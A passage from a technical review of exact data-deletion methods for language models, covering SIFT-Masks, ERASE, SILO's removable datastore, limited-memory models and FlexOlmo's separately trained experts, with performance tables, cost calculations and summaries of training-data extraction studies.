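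Storing every task vector would take as much space as storing every model, so Kuo and colleagues recompute the vector when a deletion request arrives. The provider must therefore still have the user's data and train on it once more to remove it from the model. This training must reproduce the original vector exactly, which requires the same random seed, software and hardware.

Merging loses accuracy because users' changes interfere with each other. The second user's data moved the weight by −1, but in the merged model it moves by +1. The problem grows with the number of users. On TOFU, a dataset of questions about 200 invented authors, merging all 200 models reduced the probability of the right answers to that of the pretrained model.

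Other researchers had reduced this interference with masks, which store one bit per weight for each user. Each bit sets whether that user's queries use the merged change to that weight. They computed each mask by comparing the user's model with the merged one. When a user leaves, the merged model changes, so every remaining mask has to be rebuilt, which requires retraining every remaining user's model.

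Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, avoids this by giving each weight a random sign before training. During fine-tuning, it resets to zero any change that goes against a weight's sign. A user's mask marks the weights that moved, so it depends only on that user's data and the random signs. If the sign in the example is positive, the three changes become +3, 0 and +1, with an average of about +1.33. The model applies this average to the first and third users' queries, while the second user's mask leaves the weight at its pretrained value. Deleting the first user changes the average to +0.5 without affecting the other masks.

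On TOFU, SIFT-Masks kept the probability of the right answers at 99 percent with 200 merged models. They also tested it on 2,500 Reddit users, with the task of identifying which forum a comment came from, and used LoRA adapters to save space:

| Method | Accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each user | 86% | 95 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3.01 GB |
| One adapter trained on pooled data | 74% | 38 MB |
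| Merging without masks | 59% | 38 MB |

Separate copies of the full model would have taken up about 7 TB. SIFT-Masks probably beats pooled training here because similar comments can belong to different forums depending on who wrote them. Pooled training was more accurate on questions from the programming site StackOverflow, where users' data have more in common.

The reported saving of up to 250-fold applies when all 500 users in a dataset ask for deletion one after another. Retraining a pooled model each time means going through 499 users' data, then 498, and so on, for a total of about 125,000 user datasets, while SIFT-Masks retrains on each user's data once. For a single request, the saving in training steps is at most 40-fold, because fine-tuning on one user took 20 steps and pooled training took at most 800. The older masks needed 9,980 steps, more than retraining the pooled model.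 SIFT-Masks also needs more initial training than the pooled model, with 10,000 steps for 500 users.

To choose the mask, the provider must know who sent the query. Users without a mask, including those whose data have been deleted, get the unmasked merged model, which is about as accurate as plain merging. The method therefore suits a service personalised for known users much better than a general model open to everyone.

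### Examples in the prompt

In *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2025) use in-context learning, which adapts the model without changing its weights. They put a few worked examples of the task in the prompt before the user's question, and the model infers what to do from them.

Removing an example from the prompt is easy, but the choice of the other examples may also depend on the deleted one. If the provider chose the examples at random, it only has to draw a replacement when a deleted example was in the prompt. Another method, which is more accurate than random selection on some tasks, divides the dataset into clusters of similar examples and selects the example nearest the centre of each cluster. Deleting any example can shift the centres and change the selection, so exact deletion requires repeating the clustering.

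Their method, ERASE, uses a clustering algorithm that Ginart and colleagues designed for deletion, which rounds the cluster centres to a grid. For example, a cluster of 1,000 records might have an average of 0.412, which rounds to 0.40 on a grid with points at 0.40 and 0.45. Deleting a record with the value 0.9 lowers the average to about 0.4115, which still rounds to 0.40, so the clusters stay the same. The provider has to repeat the clustering only if the average crosses a rounding boundary. In a larger dataset, clustering takes longer, but deleting one record is less likely to change the result. These effects cancel, so the expected computing time per deletion does not depend on the size of the dataset.

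The saving on deletion comes with a higher cost for every query, because the model has to process the examples each time. An earlier version of the paper, *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (2024), measured both costs with the language model LLaMA. On a task about judging whether statements about sport are plausible, a query took 7.0 billion arithmetic operations with a fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt. Deleting a record from the fine-tuned model took about 71 trillion operations on average, while deletion with ERASE cost almost nothing by comparison. The break-even point is therefore

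71 trillion / (20.7 billion − 7.0 billion) ≈ 5,200 queries per deletion.

With fewer queries per deletion, in-context learning takes less computation overall. Using four examples lowers the break-even point to about 2,600 queries, slightly below the 2,700 for a SISA ensemble of four fine-tuned models. Longer inputs also lower it. On a dialogue task with inputs around ten times as long, the measurements imply a break-even point of about 440 queries with two examples (the paper's table lists 40, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point). A popular service could easily answer millions of queries between deletion requests, and fine-tuning would then take much less computation. As with SISA, handling requests in batches reduces the computation saved relative to ordinary retraining.

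Muresanu and colleagues compared the accuracy of ERASE and fine-tuning on 15 difficult language tasks. With three or four examples, ERASE matched the fine-tuned models on several tasks but did worse on others, and the researchers know of no way to predict which tasks without trying both methods. The fine-tuned models needed only about 20 training examples to reach full accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about tasks that require thousands. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) caution in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that prompt-based methods are often specific to one scenario and may not generalise.

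### What the frozen model keeps

None of these methods can delete anything the base model learned in pretraining. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests concern only the fine-tuning data, and Kuo and colleagues state that their method cannot be applied to a model trained in some other way. If a user's forum posts were also in the pretraining text, deleting that user's adapter, task vector or prompt examples does not remove what the base model learned from the posts. TOFU avoids this problem by using invented authors, who could not have appeared in the pretraining data.

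The limitation matters more because these methods get much of their ability from the base model, whose training data they cannot delete. When Kuo and colleagues replaced a base model of 70 million weights with one of 700 million, the accuracy of SIFT-Masks on the Reddit task rose from 29 to 78 percent.

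## SILO: high-risk text kept in a removable datastore

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) extend deletion to text that would normally go into pretraining. They sort the text before pretraining begins and train the network only on text whose licence lets anyone reuse it. Copyrighted and private text goes into a datastore, a collection that the model searches when answering but never trains on. The provider can delete a book by removing it from the datastore, without changing the network's weights.

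The motive for SILO was largely legal. US fair use doctrine allows some unlicensed use of copyrighted work. Min and colleagues expect that crediting sources and letting owners withdraw their work would strengthen a fair use defence, though a provider may still need permission to put a work in the datastore. The final results are in the conference version of the paper (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). The models were small even then, and later work has changed the case for the design.

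### The Open License Corpus

Min and colleagues collected 228 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for the network and named the collection the Open License Corpus. About 31 billion tokens are in the public domain, mostly court decisions and other legal text. Another 68 billion, mostly computer code, have permissive software licences. The remaining 129 billion, including Wikipedia and many research papers, have licences that require users to credit the author. It is unclear what giving credit would mean for a language model's output, so the main experiments leave this group out and use just under 100 billion tokens.

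Code makes up 59 percent of those tokens and legal text 27 percent, while books make up 3 percent and news 0.2 percent. The Pile, a popular training set that includes much copyrighted text, is 14 percent books and 25 percent general web pages.

Text can be deleted without retraining only if it was sorted into the datastore rather than the training data. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, point out that the Open License Corpus includes conversations from Hacker News, a technology forum whose posts have no open licence. Min and colleagues had listed them under a permissive software licence. The network was trained on those posts, so removing one would mean retraining it. Min and colleagues also warn that some of the old books in the corpus may still be in copyright outside the United States, and that they did not filter out personal information.

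Training on such a narrow mixture makes the network worse at other kinds of text. Min and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They compared their SILO network of 1.3 billion weights with Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computation. The two were almost equal on court opinions, at 5.7 for SILO and 5.6 for Pythia, but on news SILO's perplexity was 23.3 and Pythia's was 12.0.

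### Looking up the next word

Min and colleagues tested two ways of using the datastore. In the more successful one, kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model), the provider runs the trained network over all the restricted text and stores a key and a value for every position. The key is a list of 2,048 numbers from the network's last layer that represents the text up to that point. The value is the next token. A book of 100,000 tokens therefore becomes 100,000 entries.

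When someone uses the model, the network computes the same kind of vector for the text so far, and a search finds the k stored keys closest to it. An entry at distance d gets the weight exp(−d/τ), where the temperature τ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The probability of a next token y according to the datastore is

P_kNN(y) = (total weight of the neighbours whose value is y) / (total weight of all k neighbours).

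The model then mixes this with the network's own prediction, P_LM:

P(y) = λ · P_LM(y) + (1 − λ) · P_kNN(y).

Suppose the text so far is "Mira sailed home to", and the network alone gives "England" a probability of 0.60, "port" 0.38 and "Malta" 0.02. The datastore holds three similar contexts: one from a novel at distance 1, followed by "Malta"; one from a magazine article at distance 2, followed by "port"; and one from a memoir at distance 3, followed by "England". Let k be 2, τ be 1 and λ be 0.5.

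The novel and the article are the two nearest neighbours, with weights of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135. P_kNN is therefore 0.731 for "Malta" and 0.269 for "port". After mixing, the probability of "Malta" is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.731, or about 0.376.

Now the novelist withdraws the book, and the provider deletes its entry. The memoir becomes the second neighbour, and P_kNN is now 0.731 for "port" and 0.269 for "England".

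| Next word | Network alone | With the novel in the datastore | After deleting the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.02 | 0.376 | 0.010 |
| port | 0.38 | 0.324 | 0.556 |
| England | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.434 |

The 0.010 left for "Malta" is half of the network's own 0.02, which never depended on the novel. All three numbers are the same as if the novel had never been in the datastore, because the network computed each entry separately and its weights did not change.

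Erasing a book's entries from the full-size datastore may not remove all of its influence. Comparing a query with a billion keys takes too long, so Min and colleagues group the keys around 4,096 centres, computed from a sample of a million keys, and search only the groups nearest to the query. If the deleted book supplied part of that sample, the centres still reflect it and can affect which neighbours a later search finds. They also tuned λ, k and τ separately for each kind of text with the full datastore in place. Strictly exact deletion would mean recomputing the centres without the book, regrouping the remaining keys and either repeating the tuning or treating the settings as fixed. This is much less work than retraining a network, but more than only erasing entries.

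### Putting passages in the prompt

In the second method, the network makes the prediction itself. The provider cuts the restricted text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, each starting halfway through the previous one. For each query, BM25, a standard search formula, picks the block that shares the most distinctive words with the text so far, and the model reads that block before continuing. This works with any language model, including one available only through a company's interface, and is faster than kNN-LM. Because the blocks overlap, most sentences appear in two of them, and the provider must remove both copies to delete a sentence.

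A retrieved block helps only if the network can use it well, and this network was trained on very little news or fiction. With kNN-LM, the retrieved tokens change the probabilities directly. Min and colleagues replaced each part of kNN-LM with Pythia in turn to find where the difficulty lies. Using Pythia to compute the keys made little difference, while using it for P_LM improved the results a lot. A network trained mostly on code and law evidently still recognises similar contexts well, even when it predicts their next words badly.

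### What the datastore achieved

The main test used eight kinds of text that the training data covered poorly or not at all. Each had its own datastore, built from other text of the same kind. For kNN-LM, each datastore was limited to about a billion tokens. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test text | SILO without a datastore | With kNN-LM | With passages in the prompt | Pythia |
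|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

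On average, kNN-LM closed 91 percent of the gap between the SILO network and Pythia, while putting passages in the prompt closed 27 percent. The 91 percent is easy to misread because SILO with kNN-LM did better than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, which offsets large shortfalls elsewhere. If it had only matched Pythia on those three, the average would be 72 percent. On books, which matter most in copyright disputes, it closed only 28 percent of the gap.

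Some of the gain probably comes from repeated text. Emails quote earlier emails, and hospital notes follow templates. In one example from Min and colleagues, the test article and the retrieved article quote the same remark about a wrestling programme. Finding such repetition is a real ability, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle original writing.

The comparison also favours SILO because Pythia had no datastore, although kNN-LM lowers Pythia's perplexity too. Each test also used a datastore of the right kind of text, whereas a general service would have to search one mixed collection or guess which datastore to use. However, perplexity kept falling as the datastores grew, so a billion tokens may be far from the size at which it stops improving.

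Min and colleagues also tested the model on ten classification tasks without worked examples. Average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 71.1 percent with kNN-LM, compared with 70.8 percent for Pythia. Most of the gain came from six tasks of judging whether a review is positive or negative, for which the datastore held other reviews. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 56.0 to 55.2 percent. One dataset is weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because similar contexts often share a next word and much less often a line of reasoning.

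None of these tests required the model to write at length, and low perplexity is weak evidence of good open-ended writing. In a perplexity test, the model always continues from a real author's words, but when it writes freely it searches the datastore with its own words, so one poor retrieval can affect the next.

### The Harry Potter test

Min and colleagues used the seven Harry Potter novels to show what a withdrawal would do. They measured the model's perplexity on each novel with two datastores of about a billion tokens of books. The first included the other six novels but not the one being tested, and the second included none of the series.

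| Model | Average perplexity on the seven novels |
|---|---|
| SILO without a datastore | 17.4 |
| SILO, datastore without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
| SILO, datastore with the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia | 10.1 |

The full datastore improved perplexity by 4.5 points, and removing the series eliminated 3.6 points of that gain. Other fiction also helps to predict fiction, and some of the other books may quote or discuss the series, so the remaining 0.9 points are not a sign of failed deletion. The test measures how much six novels help predict a seventh, so it does not show whether the model could still reproduce a passage from a deleted book.

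An example from the Harry Potter novels shows how easily a provider can trace a prediction to its source. When the sixth novel mentions a mass breakout from Azkaban, the wizards' prison, the model predicts the name using a sentence retrieved from the fourth. Min and colleagues suggest that a provider could use such links to credit or even pay authors.

### Speed and storage

kNN-LM is slow because it runs a search for every token. On one graphics processor, the network alone handled about 1,829 tokens per second. It handled 420 with passages in the prompt, and only 14 with a kNN-LM datastore of a billion tokens. Searching one group of keys instead of eight raised the speed from 14 to 71 tokens per second, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 14.2 to 14.6. The test machine had a slow disk, so better hardware would narrow the difference but probably not eliminate it.

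Storage is easier to reduce. Min and colleagues compress each key to 64 bytes, so a billion keys take up about 64 GB, less than 2 percent of the uncompressed size. In a test with a smaller datastore, the compression raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.8. But a datastore the size of a modern training set, with a trillion tokens, would take up 64 TB even compressed.

Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, still list speed, memory and scale as open problems. They note that existing datastores hold at most a few billion words and that nobody has a practical way to search trillions of keys. The SILO paper mentions training a separate expert on each high-risk source as an alternative that avoids the search. FlexOlmo, a model with experts from separate data owners, later took this approach.

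### Leaks while the text is in the datastore

While a text is in the datastore, the model can copy it word for word, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not prevent this. But they say the provider knows which entry each prediction came from, and can block the output or attach a copyright notice.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured how much data an outsider could extract from kNN-LMs built from GPT-2 and the Enron emails. Their attacks used only the access an ordinary customer would have. In one attack, they prompted the model with phrases that often come before a phone number, email address or web address, and counted how many real ones it produced. In another, they tried to recover whole passages, and counted a success when the output overlapped heavily with a real email.

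| Model | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| GPT-2 with the emails in a datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore leaks more than fine-tuning on the same data. In the SILO arrangement, shown in the third row, the datastore leaks more identifiers than fine-tuning does, but not more whole passages. Text kept out of the weights can still leak from the datastore.

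Identifiers are fairly easy to protect. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated public ones in both the datastore and the fine-tuning data, the attack recovered none of the originals, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. Replacing identifiers does not help a novelist, who needs the whole text protected.

Their last experiment comes close to a deletion test. They replaced all the emails in the datastore with public text and repeated the attack on passages. They still recovered 561 passages with the fine-tuned network, because its weights had learned from the emails, but none with the original GPT-2. Emptying a datastore is therefore enough to delete its text only if the network never trained on that text. SILO meets this condition for all text that its builders sorted correctly.

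### Openly licensed text since 2023

SILO started from the observation that a network trained only on permissively licensed text performs badly on most other text, but this is less true now. In 2025, Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, which holds 7.6 TB of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, compared with 0.85 TB from 12 sources in the Open License Corpus. They trained two otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion weights, one on each collection, and the Common Pile model did better on every benchmark they used.

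They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion weights each. Comma did about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. Comma was better at code and factual knowledge and worse at common sense. But the Llama models date from 2023, and Comma was well behind Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on at least 18 times as much text. Open text is also still scarce, and Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

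*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) compared nine datasets by training identical models on each. The Comma data did worse than the best filtered web text. In models with 1.7 billion weights, MixtureVitae, another permissive dataset, came close on average to FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded set of educational web pages. This was because two of the tests reward practice with instructions and reasoning, and MixtureVitae contains a lot of both. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Permissive datasets now exist in other languages too, including *The German Commons* (2025), which has 154 billion tokens.

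A provider building SILO today could therefore start from a much better network and rely less on the datastore. The datastore would still be useful for personal blogs and text about hobbies and sport. Kandpal and colleagues note that such text is poorly represented in the Common Pile, and most of it is in copyright.

Better data does not make the network's own training text removable. Kandpal and colleagues left out Hacker News and several other sources because of "license laundering", where someone reposts a work under a licence they had no right to give. They admit that some such works have probably slipped through. They collected the text in late 2024, and owners may have changed their licences since. Anyone with a valid complaint about text in the Common Pile is in the same position as the Hacker News users.

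### Models trained to look facts up

SILO attaches a datastore to a network that trained without one. A newer type of model learns to use a datastore during pretraining. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced this type in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* and now call such models limited-memory language models.

A smaller model first went through Wikipedia and marked specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each consisting of a person or thing, a relation and a value. The training text also includes a lookup just before each marked fact. The network learns to write the lookup, but the loss leaves out the value that comes back, so training doesn't reward the network for knowing that value. When the finished model needs a date, it writes a query, receives the closest match from the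 database and continues generating text.

This model has 382 million weights and scored 31.9 percent on FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims in a generated biography that are true. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data scored 14.0 percent, and Llama2-7B, which has 18 times as many weights, scored 34.0 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, the dataset of invented authors, by removing the database entries for 5 percent of the data. There was then no statistically significant difference between the edited model's answers and those of a model trained without the deleted authors. The edited model was as useful as before on everything else. NPO, an approximate method that trains the weights further to suppress the deleted answers, made the model less useful.

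Even so, this is not exact deletion. A test that finds no difference does not prove that none exists, and here there is a clear reason to expect one, because the network read the deleted authors' data during training. The loss leaves out the marked values, but the network still learns to predict later words from text that contains them, and any fact that the marking missed is trained on like any other text. Removing a database entry does not change the weights. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains. With the database switched off, their model still completed 38.5 percent of the statements in T-REx, a test of filling in missing facts, compared with 52.0 percent for the ordinary model.

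*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to simple relations. Its datastore holds short pieces of text of any form, each linked to its source document. The model searches the datastore with an internal vector, much as kNN-LM does. Unlike kNN-LM, it searches only when it needs a fact. The largest version has 2.2 billion entries. Deleting entries again passed the TOFU test without making the model less useful.

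Feldman and colleagues also switched the datastore off to see what the weights had kept. These are the scores of their models with 360 million weights, trained on Wikipedia and general web text:

| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, datastore off | 9.2 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

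On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, this very small model does about as well as GPT-4o mini, but it loses almost all of that ability when the datastore is removed. On T-REx, it still gets a third of the answers right without the datastore. A model can guess some of these answers without having memorised them, such as a person's native language from their name, so the table does not show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memorisation. FactScore is even harder to interpret, because the model does better than the ordinary one even without its datastore.

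The two approaches could be combined. A provider can add new text to Co-LMLM's datastore without further training, by marking the facts and running the trained network over the text once. It could therefore train the network on openly licensed text alone and add the restricted text afterwards. Deleting a restricted document would then be exact in the same sense as in SILO, and the model would not have to search at every token. Feldman and colleagues filled their datastores with text from the collections they had used for training, so they did not test how well such a model would work.

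## FlexOlmo: experts trained separately by each data owner

SILO keeps restricted text out of the network's weights, which makes deletion easy but means the network never learns from that text. FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) can learn from restricted text because each data owner trains a separate part of the language model on their own computers. The owner shares only the trained weights, and whoever runs the model can later leave them out. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released FlexOlmo in July 2025.

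The design builds on earlier ways of combining language model parts trained on different kinds of text. In Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), copies of one starting model train separately on different datasets. The provider then averages their predictions, giving more weight to models that assign the input a higher probability. Deleting a dataset means dropping its model, as in SISA, but the models are combined only through their final predictions. DEMix and Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) instead put the specialised parts inside a single network. BTX places the feedforward networks of separately trained models side by side and averages the other weights, such as those in the attention layers. The specialised parts were not trained with these averaged weights, and the merged network has not yet learned which part should handle which token. BTX therefore trains the merged network on all the datasets together.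 After that, every weight may depend on every dataset, so dropping a part no longer deletes its data. Shi and colleagues describe DEMix as needing joint training too.

Federated learning also lets owners keep their data on their own computers. The owners train a shared model in rounds, and a server combines their updates after each round. But each new round starts from weights that all the owners have influenced, so one owner's data can affect the whole model, as in pooled training, and storing the data locally does not make that influence removable.

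### One layer of the model

In a transformer layer, attention combines information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks in each layer, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them process each token. Developers usually choose this design to save computation and train all the experts together, but FlexOlmo uses it to keep the owners' data separate.

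Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token when it reaches the experts. The layer's output is

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores,

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The scores come from a table W with one row per expert:

r(x) = Wx.

Expert i's score is therefore rᵢ · x, the dot product of its row rᵢ with the token's numbers. The score is high when the token resembles the text that the row represents. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

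### Training against a frozen public model

Every owner starts from the same public model, trained on data that anyone may use. The owner builds a version with two experts in each layer, both copied from the public model's feedforward network. Training on the owner's data changes only one of these experts and its router row. The other copy, the public expert, stays frozen, along with its router row and the attention layers.

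Shi and colleagues found that if each owner continues training the whole public model, as in BTM, the resulting models drift too far from each other and from the public model to merge well. Freezing the public expert and the public attention layers prevents much of this drift. Each new expert learns to work with these frozen parts, which remain after the merge, and so indirectly learns to work with the other owners' experts.

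The router row starts as a summary of the owner's data. The owner passes 1,000 documents through GritLM-7B, a model that turns each document into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. Training then adjusts the row along with the expert. When the researchers started the rows from random values instead, the rows ended up very similar to one another, which made it harder to combine several experts.

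Each owner's training compares the new expert only with the public one. Teaching the router to choose between the news and mathematics experts would take data from both owners. The frozen public row gives all the scores a common reference point, but a news row that only has to distinguish news from general web text might also give high scores to mathematics. To make the rows more selective, Shi and colleagues add a negative number bᵢ, the bias, to each owner's score. The owner's expert beats the public one only if

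rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x.

With a bias of −0.5, if a token scores 1.0 for the public expert, it must score more than 1.5 for the owner's expert to rank above the public expert. The bias is meant to limit the owner's expert more closely to text like the owner's. It may matter only in training, because vLLM, a program for running language models, runs the released FlexOlmo without a router bias.

### Merging the experts and removing one

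Merging needs no further training. The provider places all the experts side by side in each layer and stacks their router rows to form W. To add an owner, the provider adds one expert and one router row to each layer, and it deletes that expert and row from every layer to remove the owner.

Suppose a merged model has four experts and uses two for each token. A token from a news article reaches one of its layers with these scores, including any bias:

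| Expert | Score | Weight with the news expert | Weight after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2.0 | 0.61 | none |
| Public | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.14 (not used) | 0.35 |
| Code | −1.0 | 0.03 (not used) | 0.08 (not used) |

At first, the layer outputs 0.61 · M_news(x) + 0.22 · M_pub(x). The two weights add up to only 0.83 because, in vLLM's code, the model does not rescale them after choosing the experts. Once the provider removes the news expert and its row, the layer outputs 0.57 · M_pub(x) + 0.35 · M_math(x).

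The other three scores stay the same, because each depends only on its own row and the token. Their weights change because softmax now divides by a smaller total, but they exactly match the weights in a model merged without the news expert. The next layer receives a different x and may choose different experts, but its input and choices also match that model's.

The provider can also switch an expert off for some users and leave it on for others. Shi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that should draw on a company's internal code only for engineers with access to that code. The weights of a switched-off expert remain in storage and the provider can switch it on again, so deletion also requires erasing the stored expert, its router rows and any checkpoints from its training.

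### Size and accuracy

The public model has 7 billion weights in 32 layers. Shi and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens of web text, which took three days on 512 H100 processors. They then trained seven more experts for 50 billion tokens each, on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The merged model has 37 billion weights and eight experts, four of which are active for each token. It uses 20 billion weights per token, and the four idle experts hold the other 17 billion. Each expert therefore has a little over 4 billion weights, and the shared parts have about 3 billion.

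The researchers first tested a smaller version with four experts (public, mathematics, code and educational text) on 24 tasks, then the full version on 31 tasks, so the averages in the two columns cover different sets of tasks. Router tuning is an optional round of training after the merge.

| Model | Four datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 | 41.8 |
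| BTM | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Joint training, equal compute | 46.3 | not tested |
| Joint training, equal data | 51.5 | not tested |

The last two rows show mixture-of-experts models trained jointly on the combined data. Joint training takes about twice as much computation per token as FlexOlmo's training, so the joint model with the same compute as FlexOlmo saw only half the data. FlexOlmo scored slightly higher than that model, but 3.7 points lower than the joint model that saw all the data. Part of the 3.7-point gap comes from the latter model's additional computation and part, presumably, from keeping the datasets separate in FlexOlmo. The gap was largest on code, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the model that saw all the data scored 27.0.

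FlexOlmo beat BTM by about 10 percent in both experiments. The comparison with BTX is less informative. BTX scored 40.0 in the four-dataset test, but Shi and colleagues trained it after the merge on public data alone, because their rules did not allow pooling the owners' data. The result shows that BTX works poorly without its joint training, but it doesn't show whether FlexOlmo would beat BTX trained as intended.

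Specialists trained on one dataset got worse at almost everything else. The news specialist scored 77.7 on writing news, slightly above the public model's 76.0, but averaged only 32.5 over all tasks. The merged model largely avoided such losses and scored 80.7 on news, better than the specialist. It scored lower than the specialists on mathematics (48.5 versus 53.1) and code (17.2 versus 21.0). BTM scored 24.0 on code, above both the merged model and the specialist.

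Just over half of FlexOlmo's 10-point gain over the public model in the eight-dataset test comes from mathematics and code, where the public model scored only 8.2 and 1.1. The average of the other nine scores rose from 50.8 to 56.7, which is still a useful improvement, but the gains were less even than the overall average suggests.

The gains also require more computation when the model runs, because it uses nearly three times as many weights per token as the public model. Performance on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, stopped improving once four experts were active, so using all eight would have added computation without a clear benefit.

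### The 41 percent figure

Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but this does not follow from their averages. An increase from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24 percent, and one from 36.9 to 47.8 is about 30 percent. Averaging the relative gains on each group of tasks does not give 41 percent either. In the eight-dataset test it gives about 189 percent, because the code score rose nearly sixteenfold, from 1.1 to 17.2.

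The paper does not explain how the 41 percent was calculated. The introduction links it to the 31 tasks of the larger test, but the results section reports it with scores from the smaller one. The NeurIPS 2025 version repeats the figure. The 10.1 percent improvement over BTM does match the averages in both tests. The gain of 10 points is a better guide to what the experts added than the 41 percent.

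### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each part contributes, Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method in the four-dataset test, without router tuning.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.7 |
| Without the bias | 45.8 |
| Without the bias or the document-based router rows | 44.4 |
| Without training alongside the frozen public expert | 38.8 |

Training each expert alongside the public expert matters most. Without this, the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3, and the merged model averaged only about 2 points better than the public model alone. There would then be little reason to include the experts, even though they could still be removed.

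The evidence that the bias helps is weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 0.9 points in a test with 100 questions per subtask. Shi and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that repeating the training runs would have been too expensive.

The NeurIPS version has the same main results but adds two comparisons. The first merges the specialists by averaging their parameters, giving more weight to those that assign the test input a higher probability, and the merged model scores 42.2. The second starts the router rows from the public model's own representations instead of GritLM's. This lowers FlexOlmo's score from 46.7 to 43.5, so the choice of outside document model seems to matter.

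The NeurIPS version also leaves out a test from the preprint, in which Shi and colleagues added experts for mathematics and code to a stronger public model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. The combined model did better than OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary model trained from the same checkpoint with equal compute, but took about three times as much computation to run.

### Removing the news expert

To test an opt-out, Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the merged model. The model's score on news writing fell, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. This suggests that an owner can leave without making the model much worse for everyone else, which exact deletion alone does not guarantee.

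The test is less informative about deletion itself. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of a news article and had another language model grade the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and clarity. A model can write fluent news without remembering any particular article, and the public model already scored 76.0 on this test. The researchers did not check whether the model could still recall facts or passages from the news data. They also did not compare it with a model merged without the news expert, though removing the expert from an untuned merge would produce an identical model by construction.

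### Extracting text from an expert

A shared expert's weights may contain some of its owner's data, even though the owner does not share the data directly. To measure how much could be extracted, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and gave the model the first 32 tokens of each. They generated ten 256-token continuations of each document and counted it as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

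| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo including the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1 percent is a useful baseline because some openings largely determine the text that follows. Shi and colleagues inspected these cases and concluded that the model could complete them without having seen the documents. To check that the attack works, they also ran it on a model deliberately trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, and extracted 60 percent.

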